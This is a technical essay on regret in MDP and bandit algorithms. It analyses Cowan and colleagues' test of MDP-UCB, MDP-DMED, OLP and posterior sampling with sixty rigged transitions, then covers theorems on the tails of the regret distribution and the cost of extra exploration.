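MDP-UCB and MDP-DMED solve the same problem in reverse, since MDP-UCB fixes a KL distance and finds the highest value within it, while MDP-DMED fixes a value and finds the smallest KL distance that reaches it. In the three-state example, suppose that the leading action has an estimated value of 1.25. MDP-DMED then finds the same vector as before, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5, at the same distance of 0.218. The required number of uses is ln 360 / 0.218 = 27, which is how many times the agent has used the repair.

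Let K̃(ρ) be the smallest KL distance at which a neglected action's value reaches ρ. In a state with two actions, the rules return to the neglected action when

$$\text{MDP-DMED: } N\,\tilde K(\hat L^*) < \ln t \qquad\qquad \text{MDP-UCB: } N\,\tilde K(u^*) < \ln t$$

where u* is the leading action's index. The only difference is that MDP-UCB also gives the leading action the benefit of the doubt. Since u* is at least as high as L̂*, any record that makes MDP-UCB try the lower-ranked action makes MDP-DMED try it too.

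The size of this difference depends on the record. Suppose that the machine's agent starts with a log in which only 10 of 100 overhauls worked, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.108. Suppose also that its estimate for the quick fix stays at the true rate of 0.3. The agent loses 0.2 per step while it waits. Solving each rule's own condition gives the following waiting times:

| Rule | First return to the overhaul | Reward lost by then |
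|---|---|---|
| OLP | step 16,000 | 3,000 |
| MDP-DMED | step 40,000 | 8,000 |
| MDP-UCB | step 110,000 | 22,000 |
| MDP-PS with parameters N + 1 | 2.1 million steps on average | 420,000 |
| MDP-PS as printed | 5 million steps on average | 1 million |

MDP-UCB is slower here than OLP and MDP-DMED. But when Cowan and colleagues rigged the early data, MDP-UCB's average regret barely rose, while MDP-DMED's rose sharply. The retry conditions alone can't explain this, since they favour MDP-DMED.

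Cowan and colleagues attribute MDP-DMED's high and variable regret in ordinary runs to its "epoch" structure, in which the agent can be trapped with wrong actions for exponentially long periods. The rule as printed has no explicit epochs, but it does leave long gaps between tries of an action, because each further try requires ln t to grow by about K̃, which multiplies t by e^K̃. For an accurately estimated quick fix, each try comes when the step count is about 1.8 times what it was at the last one. MDP-UCB has nearly the same gaps, so they don't distinguish the two rules either.

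Research on bandits also treats the two approaches as closely related. *The Sliding Regret in Stochastic Bandits* (2023) puts KL-UCB, the bandit version of the KL index, in the same family as IMED, a successor to DMED, because they behave similarly in the long run. But it also found that a term in IMED's index that becomes negligible in theory still mattered at step 10,000, where the runs of Cowan and colleagues end. Similar long-run behaviour therefore doesn't guarantee similar results in runs of that length.

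Two agents with the same confidence regions can also perform quite differently because of details outside the KL condition. KL-UCRL, an optimistic algorithm, recalculates its policy only at the start of each episode. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) changed the rule for ending episodes and found much better behaviour in single runs of moderate length. The four algorithms here recalculate at every step, so this explanation doesn't apply to them.

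In an MDP, unlike in the bandit example, none of the four rules will ever try an action that would look worse than the leading one even if it were certain to lead to the most valuable state. This comparison uses estimated state values, so if those are wrong, the agent has to correct them through its other actions before it will reconsider the neglected one.

### What has been proved

The strongest theorem concerns a relative of MDP-UCB. *Optimal Adaptive Policies for Markov Decision Processes* proves that a class of index policies attains the best possible growth rate. Tewari and Bartlett point out that the proof assumes the agent knows in advance which transitions are possible. Pesquerel and Maillard add that the 1997 algorithm's set of well-sampled actions can be empty in some states early on. The algorithm therefore needs a mechanism to force certain choices, and it works well only after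 many time steps.

The 2019 version drops that mechanism and falls back on all actions when the set is empty. Cowan and colleagues say the modification in the version their theorem covers is "largely for analytical benefit", which is plausible but unproven. They call MDP-UCB provably optimal in their conclusion, but the theorem doesn't cover the algorithm they ran.

Similarly, Tewari and Bartlett's proof of logarithmic regret doesn't directly apply to the 2019 version of OLP, which leaves out one step of their algorithm. When all the actions that look best in the current state are about to fall below the sampling threshold, that step requires the agent to take one of them instead of following the index. This keeps the best-looking actions in the calculation of state values.

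The 2019 papers offer only simulations for MDP-DMED and MDP-PS. The regret curves of all the algorithms looked logarithmic over 10,000 steps, and Cowan and colleagues left proofs to future work.

Later proofs cover related algorithms. The closest to MDP-DMED is Pesquerel and Maillard's IMED-RL, which takes the action with the lowest value of

$$N(x,a)\,K_a + \ln N(x,a)$$

where K_a is again an estimated KL distance from being best. The idea is that an action's share of the visits to a state should be at least e^(−NK), roughly the probability that it is really the best action there. Taking logarithms turns this into a requirement that the index be at least ln N(x), and the agent picks the action that comes closest to violating it or violates it most. IMED-RL also sets its sampling threshold by the most-used action in each state instead of the total number of visits, so the set of well-sampled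 actions is never empty. Pesquerel and Maillard proved that its regret matches the lower bound when every policy keeps returning to every state, even if the agent has to learn the rewards too. Their proof doesn't carry over automatically to MDP-DMED, which has a different index and threshold.

Posterior sampling has weaker guarantees. Pesquerel and Maillard noted in 2022 that nobody had proved that PSRL, a version that draws complete models, matches the lower bound. *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017) gives a worst-case bound for a modified version with more optimistic draws. Up to logarithmic factors, its regret is at most on the order of DS√(AT), where D is the longest expected time to get from one state to another by the best route. This bound covers difficult MDPs as well as easy ones, but it grows much faster than ln T and doesn't apply to MDP-PS.

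Other results apply to algorithms that plan with complete models. *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2010) introduces KL-UCRL and proves a logarithmic bound on its expected regret. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) presents an algorithm that attains the best possible constant even when the agent has to travel deliberately to reach some states.

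Proved regret rates can be a poor guide to regret over realistic periods in MDPs too, as in the two-action example. *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) tested three algorithms on a standard machine-maintenance problem with four states, using 1,000 runs of 100,000 steps each. UCRL2, which has a proved logarithmic bound, had about 83 times the regret given by the asymptotic limit. IMED-RL and PSRL stayed below that limit throughout, although only IMED-RL has a proof of optimality.

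Regret below an asymptotic limit doesn't contradict the theorem. The same work examined a similar problem in which doing nothing to a badly deteriorated machine is slightly better than overhauling it. There, IMED-RL and PSRL still chose the overhaul on 23% and 30% of visits to that state, respectively. Their regret in the original problem was therefore low partly because there was testing they had not yet done.

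## The test with sixty rigged transitions

Cowan and colleagues ran their four algorithms on the same small MDP, starting the agent with either an empty record or a record of sixty transitions chosen to mislead it. MDP-PS had the lowest regret when it started with an empty record, but its regret was far higher with the misleading one. MDP-UCB's regret hardly changed. The researchers published regret only as curves. The gains, indices and waiting times below are calculated from their transition and reward tables, except where the text credits a result to them.

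### The problem and the ordinary runs

The MDP has three states, x1, x2 and x3, and the same two actions, a1 and a2, are available in each.

| State | Action | Probability of x1 next | Probability of x2 next | Probability of x3 next | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | a1 (best) | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| x1 | a2 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| x2 | a1 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.47 |
| x2 | a2 (best) | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
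| x3 | a1 (best) | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| x3 | a2 | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.63 |

State x1 gives little reward, so a good policy leaves it quickly and stays away. The best policy spends 13% of its time there, 43% in x2 and 44% in x3, and its gain is 0.716. If we set the value of x1 to zero, the optimality equation gives 0.515 for x2 and 0.856 for x3. Taking the wrong action once then loses 0.15 in x1, 0.66 in x2 and 0.57 in x3.

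These values also show that the problem requires little exploration. In x3, a2 would be worth only 0.63 + 0.856 = 1.486 even if it always led back to x3, the most valuable state. The best action there is worth 1.572, so no transition probabilities could make a2 better. Only the wrong actions in x1 and x2 contribute to the lower bound on regret, which is about 1.13 ln T, or roughly 10 after 10,000 steps. The bound holds only in the limit, but it gives a sense of scale for the losses below.

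Cowan and colleagues simulated each algorithm 100 times over 10,000 steps and plotted the mean regret with a 95% confidence interval. All four curves looked logarithmic. MDP-PS had the lowest regret and the smallest variance. OLP had higher regret than MDP-UCB, as the researchers expected because OLP's confidence region is looser.

MDP-DMED did worst, and its variance was large and seemed to grow over time. Cowan and colleagues attribute this to its long epochs of wrong actions, but they also see a benefit, because the algorithm takes the best actions for exponentially long periods once it finds them. A mean curve can't confirm this explanation, since a few runs with one long bad stretch can produce the same average as many runs with scattered mistakes. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* uses a separate measure, the regret of exploration, to capture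 such stretches within single runs. The 2019 papers don't include a measure like this.

### The rigged record

For the second condition, Cowan and colleagues set the outcomes of ten uses of each action in each state, sixty transitions in total. For each action in each state, eight of the ten transitions went to one state and one went to each of the others. The table shows these counts and the value of each action under the agent's smoothed estimates and under the true transition probabilities. Both value columns use the state values the agent calculates from the rigged record, which are 0 for x1, 0.290 for x2 and 0.4615 for x3.

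| State | Action | Rigged transitions to x1, x2, x3 | Estimated value | Value with true probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | a1 (best) | 8, 1, 1 | 0.246 | 0.455 |
| x1 | a2 | 1, 1, 8 | 0.544 | 0.396 |
| x2 | a1 | 1, 1, 8 | 0.834 | 0.524 |
| x2 | a2 (best) | 8, 1, 1 | 0.826 | 0.995 |
| x3 | a1 (best) | 8, 1, 1 | 1.006 | 1.263 |
| x3 | a2 | 1, 1, 8 | 0.994 | 0.833 |

The rigging makes the three best actions appear to lead mostly to x1, the worst state, and the three wrong actions appear to lead mostly to x3, the best state. The resulting error varies widely between states. In x1 the wrong action scores 0.544 and the best action 0.246, while in x2 the wrong action is ahead by less than 0.01.

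No single continuous run could produce these sixty transitions. The agent leaves x2 twenty times but arrives there only six times, and in one run those two counts can differ by at most one. Ten independent samples of each action in each state could produce the record, but the probability of getting exactly these counts is about 2 in 10^48. The test therefore models a corrupted log or planted data better than it models bad luck, although Cowan and colleagues introduce it as a question about "unlucky" or unrepresentative streaks of data.

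### An inconsistency in the papers

Cowan and colleagues list the estimated optimal policy after the rigging as a2 in x1, a1 in x2 and a1 in x3. They write that it "chooses the sub-optimal action in each state", but a1 is the best action in x3 under the true MDP they describe, so the policy is wrong in only two of the three states. They make the same statement in their shorter 2019 paper, which reports the test for three algorithms and leaves out OLP.

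The smoothing formula may explain the slip. With the raw fractions 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the estimated optimal policy is wrong everywhere, because a2 in x3 is worth 1.019 and a1 only 0.964. Smoothing turns 8/10 into 9/13 and 1/10 into 2/13, which brings the estimates for the two actions close enough that a1's higher immediate reward puts it ahead. The researchers may have designed the counts with raw fractions and calculated the policy with smoothed ones, though neither paper says so.

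The slip doesn't affect the simulation, but it changes how severe the test was. An agent that kept following the listed policy would have a true gain of 0.385. If it also took the wrong action in x3, its true gain would be 0.330.

### What happened after the rigging

All the regret curves still looked logarithmic, which Cowan and colleagues took as a sign that every algorithm can recover from the bad estimates. The average regret of MDP-DMED and MDP-PS rose sharply, and the regret of MDP-PS also became more variable. MDP-UCB's average regret barely increased, and its variance stayed small. They say MDP-UCB seems to behave this way under other extreme conditions, but they don't describe those conditions. The longer paper's test also includes OLP, but they don't discuss its result separately.

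MDP-PS, the algorithm with the best results without rigging, was one of the two that the rigging hurt most. In their conclusion, Cowan and colleagues call it "highly sensitive to incorrect priors or extreme sampling errors". They leave finding the cause and rigorously examining the effect to future work.

The logarithmic shape is weak evidence of recovery, because even a very large early loss adds only a constant, as in the two-action example. A curve averaged over many runs can also flatten while a few runs still follow a wrong policy.

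### Where the reward is lost

An agent that followed the rigged policy throughout would lose 0.716 − 0.385 = 0.331 per step, or about 3,300 over 10,000 steps. Nearly four-fifths of this loss (0.258 per step) comes from the wrong action in x2, where the false lead is smallest. The other 0.073 comes from the wrong action in x1.

Even a greedy agent, which does no deliberate exploration, would usually correct that error, its worst, after one try. When it uses a1 in x2, it has a 0.88 probability of moving to x1, which is unlikely according to its record. Once it observes this transition and recalculates the state values, its estimate for a1 falls to 0.807. Its estimate for a2 is 0.824, so it switches to the right action.

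The error in x1 is harder to correct. As the agent uses a2 there, its estimate for a2 falls from 0.544 towards 0.396. That is still well above the 0.246 it expects from a1, so a greedy agent would probably keep using a2 indefinitely.

An agent that chooses correctly in x2 and x3 but stays stuck in x1 loses much less reward than one that follows the whole rigged policy. It visits x1 on only 17% of its steps. Its gain is 0.690, so it loses 0.026 per step, or about 260 over the full run. This is small compared with 3,300, but about 25 times the lower bound for the whole run. How quickly an algorithm returns to a1 in x1 can therefore greatly affect its total regret.

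### The return to the right action in x1

MDP-UCB has tried a1 in x1 ten times when it starts choosing for itself at step 60, so the permitted KL distance is ln 60 / 10 = 0.409. Within that distance, the most favourable probabilities of moving to x1, x2 and x3 are about 0.29, 0.15 and 0.56. The resulting index for a1 is

$$0.13 + 0.15 \times 0.290 + 0.56 \times 0.4615 \approx 0.43$$

This is already above 0.396, the value of a2 with its true probabilities. The agent doesn't switch immediately, because a2 also has a bonus and its estimated value still includes the rigged transitions. The bonus and the estimate both decline as the agent uses a2, while the index of a1 rises slowly with ln t. If the new transitions occur in their true proportions and the agent is in x1 on 17% of steps, the two indices meet after about 80 more uses of a2, around step 530. By then the agent has lost about 12 in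 x1.

MDP-PS needs a lucky draw. Once the estimate for a2 has settled at 0.396, a draw for a1 exceeds it only if the sampled probabilities give an expected next-state value above c = 0.396 − 0.13 = 0.266. With the printed Dirichlet parameters of 8, 1 and 1, the probability of such a draw is

$$P = \frac{1}{v_3 - v_2}\left(\frac{(v_3 - c)^9}{v_3^{8}} - \frac{(v_2 - c)^9}{v_2^{8}}\right) \approx 0.0012$$

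where v₂ and v₃ are the values of x2 and x3. (This ignores the small variation in the draws for a2, which the agent has sampled many times by then.) The agent therefore retries a1 on about 0.12% of its visits to x1. Nearly all of this probability comes from the term with v₃. Each additional false transition to x1 multiplies that term by (v₃ − c)/v₃, or about 0.42, so the chance of a retry falls exponentially as the misleading record grows.

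The uniform prior that Cowan and colleagues describe would give parameters of 9, 2 and 2, and the chance of a retry would then be about 0.34%, nearly three times as high. If the simulation used the formula as printed, the missing 1 discussed in the previous section could therefore make MDP-PS look more fragile than posterior sampling with a uniform prior would be.

The same approach gives a waiting time for each rule:

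| Rule | Uses of a2 in x1 before the agent retries a1 | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| MDP-DMED | 20 | 3 |
| MDP-UCB | 80 | 12 |
| OLP | 80 | 12 |
| MDP-PS with parameters N + 1 | 290 on average | 44 |
| MDP-PS as printed | 830 on average | 130 |

The entries for MDP-PS are measured from when a2's estimate has settled, so they slightly understate the full wait. These waits also help explain the rise in variance. With the printed parameters, the average wait of 830 visits is about half of the run. Some agents would retry a1 early, while about one in eight would reach step 10,000 without retrying it.

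### When the other estimates improve

These calculations keep the state values at their first estimates, but the algorithms recalculate them at every step. To check how much this matters, we can suppose that the agent has learned everything accurately except the outcomes of a1 in x1. Then x2 is worth 0.687 and x3 is worth 1.075. In x1, a2 is worth 0.690, while a1 appears to be worth 0.401 but is really worth 0.894.

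The more an agent has learned about x2 and x3, the more it can gain from reaching them, so an optimistic guess about a1 makes that action more attractive than before. The chance that MDP-PS retries a1 rises to 0.37% per visit with the printed parameters and 1.2% with N + 1, which cuts the average waits to about 270 and 85 visits. MDP-UCB's wait also falls, to roughly 50 uses of a2. It still returns to a1 sooner than MDP-PS, but its lead over the MDP-PS version with the uniform prior is now fairly small.

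The time to the first retry understates the difference between the two rules, because one retry isn't enough to correct the estimate. With these state values, a1 needs about 18 new observations in typical proportions before it ranks first. MDP-UCB usually collects them soon after its first retry, for the reason given in the two-action example. MDP-PS has to wait for another lucky draw each time, although the waits get shorter. After its first retry, its chance of choosing a1 on the next visit rises from 0.37% to only 0.49% if the retry led to x2, and to 1.8% if it led to x3.

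This is a plausible explanation for the sharp rise in MDP-PS's regret and for MDP-UCB's stability. But it is a calculation about one action in one state, and nobody has checked it against the actions recorded in the simulated runs.

### MDP-DMED's unexplained rise

The waiting times don't explain why MDP-DMED's average regret rose sharply, since the rule returns to a1 in x1 after about 20 uses of a2, sooner than any of the others.

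The near-ties in x2 and x3 may be part of the answer. MDP-DMED tests an action more often the closer it appears to be to the leading one. In x3, the right action initially leads by only 0.0115, so under this rule the agent should have tried the wrong action about 1,700 times by step 60, but it has tried it only ten times. On its first visit to x3, the agent therefore takes the wrong action, even though it already ranks the right one first.

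Each use of the wrong action lowers its estimate, so the required number falls quickly. With the initial state values and typical transitions, the agent stops after using it about 16 times in x3. A similar process in x2 leads the agent to use the wrong action about nine times after a2 has taken the lead. In these tests together, the agent loses about 15 in reward, which is more than the lower bound for all 10,000 steps.

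MDP-UCB avoids these tests because it is optimistic about the leading action as well as the other one. In the rigged record, the wrong action in x3 already leads mostly to the best state, so its index can't exceed 0.63 + 0.4615 = 1.09, however optimistic the agent is. The right action leads mostly to the worst state in the record, which leaves much more room for optimism, and its index is 1.19. In x2, the right action's index is 1.01, while the wrong action's can't exceed 0.93. MDP-UCB therefore chooses correctly on its first visit to either state, even in x2, where its estimates favour the wrong action.

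MDP-PS as printed has a smaller version of the same problem. It draws from the raw counts, so its average draw initially favours the wrong action in all three states, including x3. The false lead disappears after about three uses of the wrong action in x2 and about five in x3, with a total loss of about 5.

A loss of 15 would add noticeably to MDP-DMED's regret, but we can't tell from the published curves whether it makes up most of the increase. The algorithm already had high and variable regret without any rigging. Bad early data might also have made its later long stretches of wrong actions more frequent. A rerun that recorded how often each algorithm took each action in each state would separate these possibilities.

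### How far the result generalises

Cowan and colleagues report results for one small problem, with one pattern and one amount of false data. They say there is nothing special about the problem's numbers and that they saw similar results in the ordinary test with other numbers, but they don't publish those comparisons. They also don't say whether the rigged test used the same 100 runs per algorithm as the ordinary one.

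The amount of rigging probably matters a great deal. If we double every count, to 16, 2 and 2, the smoothed estimates favour the wrong action in all three states, as the papers claim for the original counts. With state values held at their new first estimates, MDP-PS as printed would retry a1 in x1 on about one visit in 110,000, so in practice never during the run. MDP-UCB would return to a1 at around step 6,000, after losing roughly 150 in x1, or nearer to step 2,000, after losing roughly 50, if it had already learned the other transitions. Its regret would no longer look almost unaffected. The reported stability may therefore hold only up to a certain amount of false data, and the test doesn't show how much.

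The pattern of the rigging also suits optimistic rules. In x2 and x3, the false data leave the right action with more room for improvement than the wrong one, and MDP-UCB acts on that difference. An attacker who understood the rule could make the right action look reliably mediocre, for example by recording only transitions to a middling state. The actions also share the same next states and have known rewards, which limits the error in any estimate of their value.

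No theorem supports the ranking of the algorithms after rigging, and the guarantees for standard posterior sampling in MDPs (PSRL) are incomplete even without rigging. Boone, Kone and colleagues (2026), in *Towards instance-dependent regret optimality in Episodic MDPs with Posterior Sampling*, note that nobody has proved a worst-case bound on PSRL's regret that holds for every fixed MDP. The existing bounds average over MDPs drawn from the agent's prior, and a misleading prior breaks the assumption that the true MDP was drawn that way.

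Boone and colleagues propose a variant that uses the random draw only to decide when to explore. It divides time into fixed-length episodes that all begin in the same state. At the start of each episode, the agent draws a complete model from its beliefs, using a uniform prior with parameters N + 1. If the drawn model's optimal policy would do worse in the estimated model than the estimated optimal policy, the agent follows a fixed exploration policy for the episode. Otherwise it follows the estimated optimal policy. The exploration policy must have some chance of taking every action in every state it can reach, and a separate rule forces a slowly growing minimum number of exploration episodes.

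They prove that, if the MDP has a single optimal policy, the expected number of episodes in which this agent exploits a wrong policy is finite. The variant addresses a weakness of MDP-PS seen in the rigged test, where a rare draw in favour of a1 leads to only one more observation of it. In the variant, such a draw could lead to a whole episode of exploration, and the forced episodes would provide data even without such a draw. But a finite number can still be large, and the proof assumes that all the data come from the real environment. Boone and colleagues haven't tested the variant on a rigged record.

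Nobody appears to have published a replication or follow-up of the 2019 test as of October 2026. The most useful extension would vary the number of false transitions while keeping the MDP fixed, then report the distribution of regret as well as its mean. It would also need many more runs, because if each run has a 1% chance of going badly wrong, there is a 37% chance that none of 100 runs will.

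## How regret varies across runs when early luck is bad

A test of 100 runs can miss rare bad runs, but for bandits, theorems describe how likely such runs are. A run's regret is the expected reward lost through the wrong actions taken in that run. The theorems concern the regret tail, which is the probability that a single run's regret exceeds a large value x.

Fan and Glynn proved that algorithms with the lowest possible expected regret have a very heavy tail. For normally distributed rewards and many others,

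$$P(\text{Regret}(T) > x) \approx \frac{1}{x}$$

for x between a small power of T and a fixed fraction of T. The approximation concerns only the exponent. The ratio ln P / ln x tends to −1, so the true probability could be 5/x or (ln x)/x. The theorem covers every algorithm that attains Lai and Robbins's lower bound, including KL-UCB and posterior sampling, and it holds for every problem in the class, however easy.

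Algorithms tuned for low expected regret have tails about as heavy as logarithmic expected regret allows. If expected regret grows like ln T, the probability that regret exceeds a fixed fraction of T can be at most of order (ln T)/T, because a higher probability would make expected regret grow faster than ln T.

The spread of regret across typical runs is a poor guide to the chance of a very large loss. In the two-action example, where rewards have a variance of 1 and the better action leads by D = 0.1, regret after a million steps is typically about 276. Fan and Glynn quote a central limit theorem from their earlier work that gives a standard deviation of about 105 for typical runs. An agent loses 5,000 if it uses the worse action 50,000 times, and by the 1/x rule the chance of that is very roughly one in 50,000. On a normal curve with the values above, a loss of 5,000 would lie 45 standard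 deviations above the mean and would almost never happen.

These rare runs account for most of the variance in regret. Fan and Glynn show that the expected squared regret grows at least roughly as fast as T. The standard deviation over all runs therefore grows at least about as fast as √T, while the mean grows only as fast as ln T.

### A bad start and the wait it causes

We can derive the 1/x rule informally from the waiting time in the two-action example. Suppose that the first n observations of the better action average s below its true mean. Leaving out constant factors, the chance of this is exp(−ns²/2). The action then looks worse by s − D, and a UCB agent returns to it at about step x = exp(n(s − D)²/2). Eliminating n gives

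$$P(\text{wait} > x) \approx x^{-\left(\frac{s}{s-D}\right)^2}$$

The table applies this to a wait of 10,000 steps:

| Average shortfall s | Observations needed | Exponent | Rough chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 205 | −1.78 | 1 in 13 million |
| 1 | 23 | −1.23 | 1 in 87,000 |
| 2 | 5 | −1.11 | 1 in 27,000 |
| 4.4 | 1 | −1.05 | 1 in 15,000 |

(The exact normal probabilities are more than ten times smaller, but this factor hardly affects the exponent when x is very large.)

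As s grows, the exponent approaches −1. A long wait is therefore more likely to come from a few very low observations than from many slightly low ones. The agent loses D on each step of the wait, which changes the regret by a constant factor but doesn't change the exponent.

Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB on the same problem. They estimated the probability that the agent chose the worse action on at least 80% of its steps, and the exponent approached −1, as the theorem predicts. For runs of 10,000 steps, an exponent of −1 means that roughly one run in 10,000 goes this badly. An experiment with 100 runs would then have a 99% chance of including no such run, and it would need about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one.

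### The proof by a change of measure

The derivation above relies on the UCB formula, but Fan and Glynn's proof uses only one fact about the algorithm, how often it tries a truly inferior action.

The analysis compares the true problem, in which the better action has mean μ₁ and its rival has mean μ₂, with an imaginary one in which the better action's mean is lowered to m, below μ₂. Let d(p, q) be the KL divergence between reward distributions with means p and q. In the imaginary problem, an algorithm that attains the lower bound on regret tries the lowered action about ln T / d(m, μ₂) times in T steps and spends nearly all its steps on the rival.

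The same sequence of rewards could also occur in the true problem, though it is less likely there. Each observation of the lowered action reduces its relative likelihood by a factor of e^(−d(m, μ₁)) on average. Observations of the rival make no difference, because its rewards have the same distribution in both problems. Multiplying over all the tries gives a lower bound on the probability, in the true problem, that the agent spends nearly all its steps on the worse action:

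$$\exp\left(-\frac{d(m,\mu_1)}{d(m,\mu_2)}\,\ln T\right) = T^{-d(m,\mu_1)/d(m,\mu_2)}$$

For normal rewards, the ratio of the divergences is ((μ₁ − m)/(μ₂ − m))², which is the exponent from the informal derivation with s = μ₁ − m. The imaginary mean m can take any value below μ₂, and the ratio approaches 1 as m decreases without limit.

The tail arises because, after an unlucky start, the algorithm tests the better action only as rarely as it should in the imaginary problem.

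The proof also shows that about ln T bad observations are enough to cause a loss proportional to T. Each bad observation multiplies the probability of such a run by a roughly constant factor below one, so the probability falls as a power of T. In the two-action example, 34 observations of the better action that average one standard deviation below its mean keep a UCB agent away from it for about a million steps.

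Overestimating the worse action almost never causes as much regret, because continued use corrects that error. The chance that the worse action's average is still 0.1 too high after 100,000 uses is about e^(−500). Fan and Glynn confirm this by looking only at runs where the agent uses a wrong action many times. As T grows, the agent's estimate for that action is almost certainly accurate in such runs, so the error must be in its estimate of the best action.

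With more than two actions, the exponent of the tail of the regret distribution depends only on the best two. The third-best action can be chosen for most of a run only if both better actions look bad at the same time. For normal rewards, the probability that the learner uses it more than x times therefore falls roughly as 1/x².

### When the agent misjudges the rewards

If the tail of the regret distribution becomes even slightly heavier than 1/x, expected regret grows as a power of T. Fan and Glynn show that small errors in the agent's assumptions are enough to cause this.

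Suppose that the agent assumes a variance of 1 but the true variance is V. The chance of a bad start rises to exp(−ns²/2V), while the wait after it stays the same because the agent calculates its bonus with the assumed variance. The exponent becomes −1/V. Taken at face value for T = 10,000, this gives the following chances that the agent spends most of the run on the worse action:

| True variance (assumed: 1) | Exponent | Rough chance in 10,000 steps |
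|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | −0.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | −0.25 | 1 in 10 |

When the true variance is 2, the loss is proportional to T with probability about 1/√T, so the mean regret grows about as fast as √T. Fan and Glynn simulated KL-UCB with true variances V from 1 to 4, and the exponents they measured approached −1/V in each case. They state that the same result holds for posterior sampling with normal priors.

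Correlated rewards have a similar effect. If low rewards tend to follow low rewards, ten bad observations in a row are weaker evidence than the agent assumes. Fan and Glynn considered rewards in which a fraction β of each deviation from the mean carries over to the next observation of the same action. Even if the agent knows the variance exactly, the exponent is at least −(1 − β)/(1 + β), which is −0.54 for β = 0.3. This bound appeared exact in simulations.

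### Where the tail is lighter

With success-or-failure rewards there is a limit to how bad a record of n observations can look, since nothing is worse than n failures. If the better action succeeds with probability p and the other with probability q, a run of n failures has probability (1 − p)^n. KL-UCB then returns at about step (1 − q)^(−n), so the exponent is

$$-\frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln(1-q)}$$

The predicted exponent is always below −1. In Fan and Glynn's simulations with q = 0.4, the exponents approached the predicted −1.26, −1.36 and −1.46 for p = 0.475, 0.5 and 0.525.

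The tail is heavier when the two success rates are closer. For the machine's repairs, which work 80% and 30% of the time, the exponent is −4.5. The chance of twenty failed overhauls in a row is about one in 100 trillion, and even that streak would make a KL-UCB agent avoid the overhaul only until about step 1,250. If the quick fix worked 75% of the time, the exponent would be −1.16. The chance of seven failed overhauls in a row is one in 78,000, and that streak would then make the agent avoid the overhaul until about step 16,000. But the agent would lose much less per step, because the quick fix would be nearly as good.

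The full 1/x tail comes from a property that Fan and Glynn call discrimination equivalence. A class of reward distributions has this property if a sufficiently bad record for the best action is almost as hard to reconcile with the second-best action's mean as with the best action's true mean. Normal rewards have it, and so does the family of continuous distributions on a bounded range that Fan and Glynn build from the uniform distribution. A class lacks it if the lowest possible reward has a positive probability, as with success-or-failure rewards.

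These results for KL-UCB apply when the mean alone identifies the reward distribution within its family. Panda and Agrawal (2026) removed this restriction in *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards*. Their algorithm scores each action by the highest mean among the distributions in the class that are close enough, in KL divergence, to the rewards observed for that action. They proved that the algorithm attains the lower bound on expected regret for a broad range of classes and that the tail of its regret is no heavier than about 1/x.

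For rewards with finitely many known values, Panda and Agrawal also found the exact exponent. As in Fan and Glynn's proof, it is the smallest ratio of two divergences. One measures how far a misleading record lies from the best action's true distribution, and the other measures how far it lies from any distribution as good as the second-best action's. For general rewards on a bounded range, the known upper and lower bounds on the tail don't yet match. This class of rewards lacks discrimination equivalence. For example, if the best action gives only rewards of 0 or 1, it can't produce a record containing 0.5, which limits the possible misleading records.

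### From bandits towards MDPs

These theorems concern bandits. The closest case to an MDP is Fan and Glynn's analysis of rewards that follow a Markov chain, where an action's next reward depends on its last one. In one example, the best action succeeds, giving a reward of 1, on 80% of its uses in the long run, and its rival on 70%. If successive rewards are independent, the exponent is −1.34. If the best action succeeds 87.5% of the time after a success and 50% after a failure, its long-run rate is still 80%, but the exponent rises to −0.58 and expected regret grows as a power of T.

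In this model, an action's chain moves only when the agent uses that action, whereas in an MDP every action moves the agent to a new state, which changes what it can test next.

We could apply the success-or-failure bandit formula informally to the machine because the agent has a choice only in Down and Up is always the more valuable state. The better repair is therefore the one more likely to work. Transitions in larger MDPs also have finitely many outcomes, which suggests tails lighter than 1/x. But errors spread between states through the estimated values, so we can't derive the regret tail for the whole problem by combining the bandit exponents for each state.

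### How evenly two similar actions share the steps

UCB and posterior sampling share the 1/x tail for normal rewards, but they behave differently when two actions are nearly equal. In the extreme case, both actions always give a reward of 1. A UCB agent then computes the same average for both, so it picks the one with the larger bonus, which is the one it has used less. It therefore alternates between them, using each for half of the steps.

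A posterior-sampling agent that starts with all success rates equally plausible behaves quite differently. After N₁ uses of the first action and N₂ of the second, it picks the first with probability

$$\frac{N_1 + 1}{N_1 + N_2 + 2}$$

Each use of an action makes the next use more likely. This process is called Pólya's urn, and the first action's final share of steps is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. One run may use the first action on 90% of its steps and another on 10%. If both actions always pay 0, each use of an action makes the next use less likely, and each action's share settles at one half.

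Kalvit and Zeevi (2021), in *A closer look at the worst-case behavior of multi-armed bandit algorithms*, proved that under UCB the share of plays each action gets settles at a fixed value, however small the gap between the actions, and that posterior sampling lacks this property. Regret is zero if the actions are equally good, but if one is slightly better, regret depends on these shares and so can vary more between runs under posterior sampling.

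### What a lighter tail costs

The simplest remedy is to explore more. Fan and Glynn multiply the ln t in the UCB rule by 1 + b, which for unit-variance normal rewards changes the bonus to

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(1+b)\ln t}{n}}$$

With the extra exploration, an agent that would have returned to a neglected action at step n returns at step n^(1/(1 + b)) instead, and the exponent of the regret distribution's tail changes from −1 to −(1 + b). In simulations over 7,000 steps with b = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, the exponents approached the predicted values. The extra exploration also keeps expected regret logarithmic when the variance is underestimated, as long as the true variance is at most 1 + b times the assumed one.

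In return, expected regret grows 1 + b times as fast. Fan and Glynn prove that this increase is unavoidable. If an algorithm's chance of a loss proportional to T falls at least as fast as T^(−(1+b)) in every problem of the class, the algorithm must try each wrong action at least 1 + b times as often as the Lai–Robbins bound requires. In the two-action example, b = 1 raises expected regret over a million steps from about 276 to 553.

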